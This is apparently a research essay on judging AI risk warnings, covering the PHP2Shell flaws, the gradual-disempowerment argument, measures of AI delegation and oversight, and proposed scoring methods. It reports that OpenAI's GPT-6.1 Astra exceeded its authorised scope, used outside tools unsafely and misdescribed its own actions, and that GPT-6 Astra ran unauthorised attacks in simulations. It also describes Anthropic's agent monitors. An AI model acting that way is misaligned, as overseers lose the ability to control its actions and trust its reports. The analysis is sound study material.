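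Some forecasts were too strong. Mint's *Why a PHP bug is a business risk* reports the researcher Costin Raiu's warning that attackers could next take over every vulnerable web server in the world. He said only that this could happen, so the quiet weeks do not strictly refute him, but anyone who thought it likely in October was wrong.

The columnist Dave Lee replied that the calm was an achievement. In *PHP vulnerabilities*, he compares the episode to Y2K and to a thwarted terrorist attack, and calls it the defenders' most significant victory so far in the age of AI. He has a good point about the order of discovery, because if criminals had found the flaws first, they could have chosen their targets in secret while no fix existed. But he infers from the lack of disaster that the response prevented one, and that claim needs separate evidence.

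Others replied that it was too early to judge. Howard Hughes of the security company LRQA told ITPro that attackers might have stolen passwords without taking full control of a server, so servers exposed before patching could already be compromised. At least two security companies had built working attacks but did not release them. In late October one practitioner, Sanabria, thought defenders had been lucky so far and hoped the hype had helped them get support for urgent patching. His hope is reasonable, though hype can also reduce trust, as it did after Y2K.

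Early reports were unreliable. Palo Alto Networks linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, then withdrew the claim. Sophos, another security company, also retracted a report of a successful attack. On 26 October, at least two days after attackers had taken over the firewalls, SC Media wrote that there were no public reports of successful attacks. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the episode had been a real emergency.

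### About 200 of 95,000

By mid-November, the public catalogue of software flaws had roughly 95,000 entries for 2026. Only around 200 of them had reached the list, kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), of flaws that attackers are known to use. Hackaday, citing the journalist Brian Krebs, sensibly uses these figures to advise readers on what to patch first, but they don't show that the other 99.8% were never dangerous.

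The figure does not separate flaws that no attacker would ever have used from flaws that people patched in time. If each catalogue entry counts as an alarm, the catalogue's apparent precision is 0.21%. Its true precision is the share of flaws that attackers would have used without patching. That share is also 0.21% if patching prevented no attacks, 2.1% if patching stopped attackers from using 90% of the flaws they would otherwise have used, and 21% if it stopped 99%. The catalogue alone cannot show which is right.

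The share also falls whenever defenders find more flaws, even if attackers do just as much harm. Hackaday reports that by October, attackers were known to have used 26 Microsoft flaws in 2026, out of more than 4,000 that the company had fixed. That is about 0.6%. If Microsoft had fixed only 1,200, a year's total at the 2025 rate, the same 26 would have been 2.2%.

CISA's list also counts flaws rather than victims, so the two PHP flaws add two to the total whether attackers used them against 25 servers or 25 million. The list leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed. The yearly number of flaws that attackers use is more informative than the share for judging the April warning, but the number of organisations that attackers harm would be better than either.

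### What happened to the unpatched servers

For PHP, the best evidence comes from unpatched servers. About a week after the fix, the internet-scanning company Censys counted 11.2 million PHP services on a fixed version and 32.5 million on a vulnerable one, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Operators upgraded roughly 4.3 million services on each of two days, and then patching slowed sharply.

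Only 26% of the services that reported their version had been fixed. If attackers chose servers at random and the fix worked perfectly, patching would have prevented about 26% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Without it, there would have been about a third more successful attacks, which is still only a handful, so patching alone can't explain why there was no mass break-in.

This calculation has several weaknesses. More than 60 million other services did not report a version. Some Linux distributions repair PHP without changing the version number, so some of the 32.5 million services were safe. Owners of important servers probably patched first, which would have left attackers with less attractive targets. But the calculation shows only a small effect from patching, and it would have to be very wrong for patching to have prevented a global disaster.

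Old versions are a fairer comparison because their owners could not install an official fix, however worried they were. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* reports that PHP's developers made minimal fixes for some unsupported versions but none for version 7.3 or earlier. In an early count that Mint quotes, about 1.5 million of 2.6 million hosts ran a version with no fix, though some may have received one later.

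Nobody seems to have published counts of break-ins by PHP version. Still, if patches had been preventing widespread attacks, attackers should have taken over large numbers of servers that could not be patched, and by mid-November there was no sign of this. Some break-ins may have gone unnoticed, though, because owners who run outdated software are less likely to detect them. WordPress, the most popular program for running websites, depends on PHP. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*, reported on 30 October that attackers had not compromised any WordPress sites.

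A count of break-ins by patching date would be even more useful. If patching mattered, servers patched on the first day should have been broken into less often than those patched a week later. No such count appears to be public, and the firewall attacks are a poor substitute because most of the victims had little chance to patch. Zorz (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers*, reported that Palo Alto Networks had no fix on 22 October, the day before the attacks. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell erreicht Palo-Alto-Firewalls* (2026) gives 29 or 30 October as the fix date for some versions.

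The firewall attacks are good evidence that the flaws were dangerous to anyone without a fix. The attackers had studied the product closely and picked versions that suited their method, yet they succeeded against only one target in ten. That rate is a serious risk for a government network, but it may also explain why nobody repeated the attacks across millions of differently configured servers within a few weeks.

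### Decoy machines

Decoys can reveal attacks that real victims miss or hide. Amazon's decoys recorded an attempt to use the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. Somebody may have found them independently or obtained the details early, since several companies had been preparing defences for weeks.

Attempted attacks on a decoy show what attackers want to do, but they are weak evidence of whether the attacks would work elsewhere. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys running an unpatched version of PHP. This proves that the attacks could work, but it doesn't give a success rate for ordinary servers, because he had deliberately made the decoys easy to attack.

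A more informative test would use several hundred decoy websites configured like ordinary ones. The investigator would patch a random half and compare how many sites attackers compromised in each half. This would measure the effect of patching directly, without endangering anyone's data. It would miss attackers who choose their victims carefully, because they have no reason to attack an unknown website.

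Another flaw from the autumn gave the sceptics less support, and it shows that not every serious flaw of 2026 had as quiet an outcome as the one in PHP. In November the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, fixed a flaw that affected certain Linux systems. Attackers soon used it to install hidden access on decoy computers, and CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it.

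### Protection from firewalls and hosting providers

Unpatched servers could still be protected. Cloudflare switched on rules to block the PHP attacks before the flaws became public (Cloudflare, 2026). Xataka's *PHP ha sido la brecha, Cloudflare ha sido el escudo* reports that the rules went live almost eleven hours before the fix and covered free customers too. It suggests that Cloudflare's filter may have been the only protection for one in four websites.

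A shop that never heard of PHP2Shell may have escaped because Cloudflare blocked the attack. Hosting companies also patched servers for many small customers, who could only wait. This spillover weakens the comparison between patched and unpatched servers, just as shared repairs did for Y2K.

Spillover cannot explain everything. If Cloudflare covered a quarter of websites, most of the others had to rely on their own patches, other filters or the difficulty of the attack. Attackers were also altering their requests to get past the filters. The known victims fit the spillover account fairly well, because a firewall's administration page would not usually sit behind a website filter, but they fit the rival account equally well, because the attackers had built a method specifically for those firewalls. Separating the two accounts would require comparing similar unpatched servers with and without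 a filter. Cloudflare's count of blocked requests does not provide that comparison, because many of those requests would have failed anyway.

Filtering may take the least work of any part of the response, because a few engineers can protect millions of sites even when the owners are slow to patch. In November Cloudflare also filtered attacks on a flaw in software that runs on Ruby, another programming language, and again covered its free customers.

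### The cost of going offline

The PHP outages were mostly deliberate. Operators in a hurry switched services off while they patched or waited for a fix, and the harm fell on people who needed them. Banks in Japan went offline, and so did DigiD, the system Dutch residents use to log in to government services. Nobody appears to have added up the losses.

The Dutch response drew particular criticism. MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) cites a report in the newspaper de Volkskrant that many other countries acted less drastically. Those countries saw no visible wave of break-ins, which suggests that the extra Dutch shutdowns prevented little. The comparison is rough because nobody has matched similar services across countries, and a short shutdown could have prevented attacks only while it lasted.

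On 21 October, with a working attack on video and no time to test it, a brief shutdown was a reasonable precaution for a site that few people needed that day. It was harder to justify for a login system that a whole country uses, if engineers could patch it within hours or put a filter in front of it. One vendor of IT management software was therefore too general when it said in Professional Security's *Security issue affecting PHP* that organisations that went offline had definitely made the right call. The official advice was best suited to devices with no fix. Owners of the Palo Alto firewalls who blocked internet access to the administration page would have closed the route the attackers used without switching off the firewall.

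The search for flaws can also cause harm. The PHP flaws had existed for over a decade with no known attacks, and the firewall break-ins came within three days of the fix. A published fix helps attackers because they can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Announcing the flaws made people less safe in the short run if nobody else would have found them for another ten years. But two companies found them in the same month, so an attacker would probably have found them before long. OpenSSH's developers have also seen several cases in which a second researcher independently found a flaw that an AI tool had already identified.

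### Evidence for and against the April warning

Judging by the independent checks, Anthropic's claim about what its model could do has held up well. Its claim that the ability would spread has also held up, since Calif and Wiz found the PHP flaws with other companies' models four months after the warning. But they still needed experts. Calif's researcher knew where to point the model because he knew of similar faults in PHP from the past twenty years.

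The claim about harm remains largely untested. The firewall attackers used two Chinese language models along with other tools, but it is unclear from reports how much the models contributed. Beek told ITPro that a large share of the attack programs in circulation had clearly been written with AI by people who lacked the expertise to make them work. This is evidence against the idea that the models available in October let almost anyone break into servers. It is weaker evidence against Anthropic's May warning, which was specifically about what would happen if a developer released a model as capable as Mythos Preview without adequate safeguards.

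The warning would gain support if attackers with such models began breaking into unrepaired software much more often than before while similar repaired software stayed safe, or if they regularly found new flaws before defenders did. If break-ins rose equally in repaired and unrepaired software, the warning would have been right about the danger, but the repairs would have failed.

Anthropic's warning would lose support if attackers had comparable models for a year or two and unrepaired systems suffered no more harm than in 2025. Anthropic could not then attribute the lack of additional harm to Glasswing, unless it could show that shared filters or other people's repairs had protected those systems. Few break-ins in the months before attackers obtain such models would be weak evidence either way. Anthropic and its critics could agree, before the results are known, on which systems to follow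 and what increase in break-ins would support the warning.

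## What an alert about AI delegation would claim

The earlier warnings predicted deaths, failed computers or break-ins. An alert about AI delegation would predict that people will lose influence over governments, companies and other institutions that no longer depend on their work or consent. Lost influence is much harder to count than deaths, and some people would not regard it as harm.

### The disempowerment argument

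In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this could happen without any AI system seizing power or disobeying its instructions. They think institutions serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives whoever runs them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

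AI could weaken the incentives that companies and governments have to serve people. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI systems did most of the work, most people would lose their main income, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would resemble a rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore its citizens. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces would not have to worry about that.

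Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that insists on human review may be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and a country's leaders may fear falling behind if they keep people in charge of its defences. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of that money on lobbying. Even a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If a government pays an income to people who have lost their jobs to AI, they can still buy food, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

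Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while they control a shrinking share of the economy, so prosperity hides the change. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, which could end in human extinction.

### Objections to the argument

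One objection is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes such scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse and for treating the public as passive. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–1812, and the screenwriters who went on strike over AI in 2023. He also argues that the idea of an approaching "technological singularity", a threshold beyond which AI transforms society, can be self-defeating because it can lead people to prevent the singularity.

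History only partly supports this objection, since the Luddites did not stop the machines. Kulveit and colleagues also describe what happens by default, and they think people can still intervene. To that extent, their scenario resembles Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths with no response, and public resistance would be the response. But they also expect competition to defeat most piecemeal resistance. Since a strike works only while employers need the strikers, the disagreement is mainly about the timing of resistance.

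Others object that earlier technologies made most people better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those technologies took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex work, whereas AI might do the complex work too. The argument depends heavily on whether it will, and the evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers for a report published in November 2026, summarised in HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*. Employees had lost jobs to automation at only two of them. About two-thirds had cut hiring because of AI, though ten had hired more. Five had dismissed people who refused to adopt it, a small example of the pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe.

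One could also reasonably expect governments, markets and public opinion to keep each other in check. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the influence these institutions have on each other can also work against people, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both policy and culture. That example shows that the checks can fail, but it doesn't show that they will. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil revenues, although it was already one before it found oil and still taxes its citizens.

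Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread evenly enough to cause a "global and permanent" loss of influence, because Europe, China and the United States have different institutions. Kulveit and colleagues worry that countries that hold back on AI will lose economic power to those that don't. That worry seems more convincing for firms in one market than for governments, which have kept slow and expensive procedures such as jury trials for centuries.

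The argument also needs several things to go wrong together. Suppose there are four: AI replaces most human work, institutions then stop serving people, the checks fail, and nobody reverses the process in time. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 41%. At 60% each, it is 13%. Nobody has measurements that could settle which figure is closer, so the argument can't support a confident forecast, though it is a good reason to start measuring.

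### Indicators of hazard and of harm

An alert needs measurable indicators. Indicators of the hazard can change long before indicators of the harm, as with chlorine and skin cancer. The table lists three indicators of hazard and one of harm.

| Indicator | Kind | What someone would count | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions without review | Hazard | The share that take effect before any person examines them | Reviewers may approve everything unread |
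| Loss of skill | Hazard | Staff who can still do the task without the AI system | Job titles may outlast the ability |
| Cost of return | Hazard | The time and money needed to give the task back to people | Staff may manage for a day but not for a month |
| Decisions people cannot contest or reverse | Harm | Wrong decisions that still stand after the people affected have tried to change them | Few appeals may mean few errors, or no hope of winning |

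A bank may let software approve card payments without human review, and customers may be happy with that as long as a clerk can reverse mistakes. The risk grows if the bank then lays off the clerks who can do this.

The harm indicator needs more than a count of appeals. Suppose an agency's AI system refuses 10,000 benefit claims and 50 people win on appeal. Independent caseworkers reassess a random sample of 200 refusals and find 20 wrong. That suggests about 1,000 wrong refusals, of which 95% still stand. The agency could compare this with the same figure from before it used AI, since human officials also make mistakes that people can't reverse.

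Kulveit and colleagues suggest broader measures, including AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. They admit that many institutions have no outside reference point for how well they serve people. They also list as open questions how to tell useful assistance from displacement and where the tipping points are, and until those are answered, any threshold for an alert is a guess.

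### What people measure now

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model, Claude, performs. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 to AL5. At AL0, AI is not involved. At AL3, the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it works with no person involved.

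Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic calls the index a prototype and compiled it from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. Outsiders can't check the records, so they can't tell how much of the rise reflects a change in how staff describe their work.

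Even if the 26% is exact, it measures who does the work, and every task at AL4 still has a human supervisor by definition. An alert about delegation would also need evidence of how well that supervision works. Anthropic's monitoring figures come closer to measuring this. About 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in many steps) were working on its main internal platform at any time in August. Software checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people saw about 50 of them. Software therefore does almost all of this checking. The low rate of blocked actions alone doesn't show whether the agents behave well or the monitor misses things.

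Other Anthropic figures bear on whether people are still gaining skill. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that after early 2025 the junior share of the company's technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, and the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. But the company tripled in size in a year. If its technical departments grew about as fast, it has roughly twice as many juniors as before, so the falling shares are at most an early sign of a future shortage of experienced people. The customer interviews include a clearer case, a law firm where junior lawyers were losing practice because AI wrote the first drafts. The firm had them correct the drafts alongside senior colleagues. If that works, the firm has dealt with the hazard before any client suffered, and the hazard will never appear in a count of harm.

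People are also still involved in the work. By August, agents under employees' direct control were working six times as many hours as the employees, but they spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input (Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*). If the six-to-one figure includes the waiting, the agents were active for only about 1.2 times as many hours as the employees. Delegation can also fall. Anthropic's *Economic Research* reports that in November 2025 the share of conversations on its consumer service in which users handed over the whole task had dropped to 45%, while the share in which they worked with Claude had risen to 52%. Anthropic found that businesses that connect their own software to Claude still used it mainly by handing over the task.

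Independent measures are scarce. The most substantial is a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which had access to Anthropic's staff and unpublished results from August to October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI's contribution to the research explained roughly 80% of the acceleration. After allowing for wider doubts, it put the range at 1.3 to 3. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports these figures and adds that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful to support its conclusions. METR also relied on Anthropic's benchmarks. The study is useful evidence that AI speeds up the work, but it provides little evidence about whether people could take the work back.

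Staff opinion is a poor substitute for outside access. In informal polls in October, some Anthropic employees thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. That is a different quantity from METR's 1.9, but the gap is still a reason for caution. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, had already questioned a staff survey because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. Public tests of AI models are a poor substitute too. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that they cannot show how much AI is speeding up work inside the companies.

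No operating alert system for AI delegation appears to have a track record. Anthropic has an internal early-warning system for jobs at risk, but it has published no record of warnings and outcomes, and losing a job is a different harm from losing influence. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide register in which people and AI systems would record forecasts and their conditions. The register is still only a proposal, and the paper acknowledges that the forecasts would change what people do.

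### Critical slowing down

Since nobody knows the right threshold for any of these indicators, a signal that did not need one would be valuable. Ecologists have proposed such a signal for lakes, fisheries and other systems that can collapse suddenly. As some systems approach a tipping point, they take longer to return to normal after a small shock, which is called critical slowing down. In a simple model, a share φ of any disturbance remains after each day:

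disturbance tomorrow = φ × disturbance today + new shock

If φ is 0.5, a disturbance takes about three days to fade by 90%. If φ rises to 0.9, it takes about 22 days. New shocks also arrive before earlier ones have faded, so the variance of the ordinary fluctuations becomes about four times as large. An observer can look for these larger swings, or for days that increasingly resemble the day before, without deliberately disturbing the system.

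For delegation, the shock might be an hour-long failure of the software that decides which hospital patients a nurse sees first. If the queue used to recover in two hours and now takes nine, the nurses may be losing the ability to manage without the software. Measuring recovery time suits the account in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which describes gradual loss of control as small disruptions that weaken society's resilience until one event sets off a catastrophe. It would not work for a steady decline with no tipping point, which is an equally plausible form of disempowerment.

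A successful response removes this signal along with the harm. Suppose the hospital's managers see the nine-hour recovery and start monthly drills without the software. Recovery returns to two hours and no collapse follows. The record would look the same if the nine hours had been a fluke. Managers can also remove the signal while leaving the hazard. If they install a second AI system that takes over whenever the first one fails, failures no longer disrupt the queue, and the nurses may go on losing the skill without anyone noticing.

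Researchers might try to avoid this by testing the signal on systems that did collapse. The ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings warned against doing only that in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). They simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point and selected those that collapsed by chance. Common warning statistics gave more false positives in this group. A run of shocks in the same direction can make a healthy system collapse, and it also looks like slow recovery in the data.

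The fallacy in Boettiger and Hastings's title is to confuse a signal's hit rate with its precision. Suppose a signal appears before 80% of collapses but also in 10% of organisations that do not collapse, and 1 organisation in 100 collapses. Then only about 7% of signals precede a collapse. Some of the other 93% may come from organisations that acted in time, which a study of collapses alone would leave out. Boettiger and Hastings point out that experiments with replicates avoid this selection problem. For delegation, that would mean following many similar hospitals from the start, whatever happens to them, and recording which ones began drills.

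### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The public may learn little from a warning that someone heeds. On 28 September 2026, for example, OpenAI said that it had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met the company's safety standards in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It also described its own actions inaccurately more often than its predecessor did.

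These faults matter for delegation because someone who hands over a long task often has only the system's own report to check. The case is related to the disempowerment argument but doesn't address it directly, because the tests measured one model's behaviour and not whether institutions could do without that model.

OpenAI also gave up something useful. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model was better at finishing difficult tasks, and Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence with staying in scope. A model that never oversteps might also give up at the first obstacle. Critics could therefore argue that customers would have accepted the risk and managed it by setting their own permissions.

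Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this, because the release was cancelled and there is no public record of what would have followed. Even if OpenAI later releases a corrected version and little goes wrong, that will reveal almost nothing about the version it withheld. The decision cost the company sales, which is some evidence that its staff took the results seriously. But OpenAI was also under scrutiny for earlier incidents, so caution was good for its reputation too.

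The nearest comparison is GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The comparison would be much more informative if OpenAI published how often each model overstepped in the same tests and how many incidents the predecessor has caused in real use. Suppose the predecessor overstepped in 2% of tests and caused 10 incidents per million real tasks, and the new model overstepped in 6% of tests. If incidents rise in proportion to oversteps in tests, a rough forecast for the new model would be 30 per million, and people could debate whether that is too many.

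### Why delegation is harder to judge than the earlier cases

Kulveit and colleagues give no date for the disempowerment they warn about, though they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put a 40% chance on people ceding control between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction. Critics would have to wait years to check even that forecast. If a real threat had a 3% chance of becoming visible in any year, ten years without any sign of it would lower a 50% belief in it only to 42%. With Y2K, by contrast, people knew within weeks that disaster had not come.

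The harm would also happen slowly, and people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it was a harm. Suppose a minister follows an AI system's advice on nearly every bill, and voters like the results. One observer will say that elected government has become a formality, and another will say that the minister has found a good adviser. They could narrow their disagreement by asking whether the minister could still reject the advice, and whether anyone in the department could write a bill without it. Some disagreement would remain, because some people value control for its own sake and others care mainly about the results.

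Comparison groups unaffected by AI delegation will be scarce. Jedlička's uneven rollout may help, since countries that adopt AI at different speeds can be compared for a while. But a country that delegates little still competes with countries that delegate a lot and buys software from them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, firms that keep people in charge will go out of business, so the comparison group will shrink as the hazard grows. It would shrink in the same way if AI did the work better and harmed nobody.

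Finally, many of the people who issue or dismiss these warnings have a stake in the outcome. When Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26% of its research, the figure is both a warning to regulators and an advertisement to customers and investors, and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic published the index in the same week that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. President Trump, who opposes new rules, dismissed the fears as "a hoax". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI developers use, said the industry could pace itself safely. New rules would affect both their businesses.

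## How AI delegation alerts could be scored

Nobody appears to score AI delegation alerts yet, so the following procedure is a proposal. It combines methods from epidemic modelling, hospital trials and tests of staff skill. People have used each method separately, but have not combined them or applied them to delegation.

### What to register before the outcome

First, the issuer of the alert files a dated entry with someone who has no stake in the result. The table shows an entry for an invented case in which 100 public agencies use AI systems to decide benefit claims.

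| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Indicator | Share of refusals that take effect before any person examines them |
| Threshold | Above 80% for three months in a row |
| Time window | Six months from the alert |
| Harm | In a random sample of 200 refusals from those six months, independent caseworkers find at least 10 that are wrong and still stand |
| Probability of harm if the agency changes nothing | 50% |
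| Probability of harm if it restores human review at once | 20% |
| Intermediate events expected without a response | Staff catch fewer errors when they work without the AI system, and disputed refusals take longer to settle |
| Events that void the forecast | The agency replaces its AI system, or the law on claims changes |

A forecaster who can choose the threshold afterwards will usually find one that fits. Critics have the same freedom if nobody has defined harm, because they can call any number of wrongful refusals normal, so they should file forecasts too. In this case, a critic might forecast a 15% chance of harm if the agency changes nothing.

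The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub is a precedent for conditional forecasts on this scale. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it published 14 rounds of projections by several teams. Most rounds had four scenarios, based on conditions such as high or low vaccine uptake. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) scored the projections only for weeks in which a scenario had stayed close to reality, which left 31% of the total. Even in those weeks, the Hub's combined 95% ranges contained the observed figure only about 80% of the time.

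In half of the published rounds, a virus variant that no scenario had included invalidated the assumptions, after 22 weeks on average. A new AI model could do the same to a delegation forecast, which is a reason to keep the forecast window short and to list in advance the events that would void the forecast. Forecasters could misuse this list to excuse failed forecasts, so an outsider should decide, before anyone sees the harm figures, whether an event voids the forecast.

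In three rounds, Howerton and colleagues also could not assess the scenarios about distancing and similar measures. Those measures were the response, so a delegation register needs a much better record of what people did.

### Logging the response and scoring the result

The log should record when each agency restored human review, what share of refusals people examined, how long they spent on each, and how often they overturned one. Otherwise an agency could claim to have restored review when one clerk approves 400 refusals a day. Some agencies may be unable to do better at short notice. *AI Debris* (2026) argues that removing an AI system does not bring back the skilled staff and unwritten knowledge it displaced.

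The log must also cover agencies that received no alert, and record what every agency was doing before the alerts went out. As van Amsterdam and colleagues showed for hospital models, a change in measured accuracy can mean benefit or harm depending on the earlier policy. If a ministry staffs the restored reviews by taking reviewers from agencies without an alert, harm may fall at the agencies that received one and rise at the others.

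At the end of the window, evaluators score hazard, intermediate events and harm separately, in that order. For hazard, they check whether the share of unexamined refusals stayed high where nobody acted and fell where agencies responded. For intermediate events, they check whether staff lost skill and disputes took longer.

Separate scores help locate a failure. If unexamined refusals fall but wrongful ones do not, the reviewers may be approving everything, or the indicator may have little to do with harm. If wrongful refusals fall while the other two measures stay the same, something other than the restored review probably caused the improvement.

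### A worked example with 100 agencies

Suppose 40 of the 100 agencies cross the threshold. The government has enough trained reviewers for only 20 agencies at a time, so it draws lots to decide which go first. The prompt group of 20 restores human review at once, and the delayed group of 20 restores it after six months. The hospital trials used the same kind of staggered introduction. Auditors count the harm at six months, before the delayed group restores review.

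| Group | Agencies | Agencies with harm | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert, review restored at once | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Alert, no change for six months | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| No alert | 60 | 6 | 10% |

Evaluators test the alert by comparing the 45% and 10% rates, because neither of those groups responded. The difference is 35 percentage points (approximate 95% interval: 12 to 58), so the alert almost certainly picked out agencies in more danger than the rest. If all 40 had restored review at once and suffered harm at the prompt group's rate, the rates compared would have been 15% and 10%, and the alert would have looked nearly worthless.

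To test the response, they compare 45% with 15%, a difference of 30 points. The uncertainty comes from the standard error, where *p* is the share harmed in each group and *n* is its size:

standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

The standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55/20 + 0.15 × 0.85/20), or about 13.7 points. The approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 3 to 57 points.

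The interval barely excludes zero. It would have run from −2 to 52 if eight agencies in the delayed group had been harmed instead of nine. The formula is also rough for groups of 20. If restoring review made no difference, the draw would split the 12 harmed agencies at least this unevenly about 8% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better.

These results are moderate evidence that prompt review helps, but very poor evidence of how much. The best estimate is that it prevented two-thirds of the harm, but the data are compatible with anything from none of it to about 90%. The results don't justify a minister announcing that the policy prevents two-thirds of wrongful refusals, or a critic calling it useless because one test fell short of a conventional standard. The government would need about 145 agencies in each group to measure the difference to within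 10 points either way.

The same small sample can distinguish much better between two forecasts that are far apart. The forecaster gave an agency that changed nothing a 50% chance of harm, and the critic gave it 15%. If the agencies are independent, 9 harmed out of 20 is about 150 times as probable on the forecaster's figure as on the critic's. If only 3 had been harmed, that result would have been about 220 times as probable on the critic's figure as on the forecaster's.

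The delayed group also reveals exaggerated forecasts of what happens without a response. Using Boeken and colleagues' method for estimating a forecaster's error, a 90% forecast for these 20 agencies has an estimated error of 0.19, while the 50% forecast has an estimated error of about −0.01, effectively zero. Inverse-probability weighting would not change any rankings here, because both responses were equally likely in the draw.

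### Take-back drills

In a take-back drill, staff do a delegated task without the AI system for a set time while an evaluator measures how well they do it. The drill directly tests whether the agency could reverse the delegation.

Good results while the system is running are a poor guide to how well an organisation will cope when it fails. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, simulated organisations that choose how much practice to give their staff. With a weak automated checker, an organisation caught 86.8% of errors, and still caught 75.0% when the checker first failed. With a strong checker, the organisation stopped all routine practice. It caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5% when the checker first failed. These figures come from a model, not real workplaces, and depend on the assumption that a better checker makes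 human skill less valuable while the checker is working.

Gan and Gan propose planting known errors among cases that experts have already verified, then asking staff to find them without the usual tool. Evaluators have to count false alarms too, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. A standard measure combines the two:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound cases wrongly flagged)

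Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. Reviewers who catch half the errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound cases score 1.6. If they catch 90% with the same false alarm rate, they score 2.9. In a drill with 100 planted errors and 100 sound cases, the score has a standard error of about 0.25, which is small enough to tell those two results apart but too large to detect a slight decline from one month to the next.

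Evaluators should run the AI system on the same cases as the staff, because a drill shows only whether people can take a task back, not whether they should. If staff alone catch 60% of errors and the system catches 90%, handing the whole task back to people would harm claimants, even though the staff could do it.

A one-day drill also can't show whether staff could manage for months. Gan and Gan give the example of an organisation that loses 10% of its checking ability each period and whose new training only starts to help four periods after a failure begins. To have enough ability until then, it must start with about 37% more than it needs. It could start with less if the manual work itself kept people in practice, or if it could safely postpone decisions.

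Aviation and nuclear power already require something similar. According to Gan and Gan, an American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter and pass an operating test every year. But rules on practice are of limited use if nobody measures compliance. The US aviation regulator urged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly manually more often, and three years later government auditors found that the regulator could not tell how often they did.

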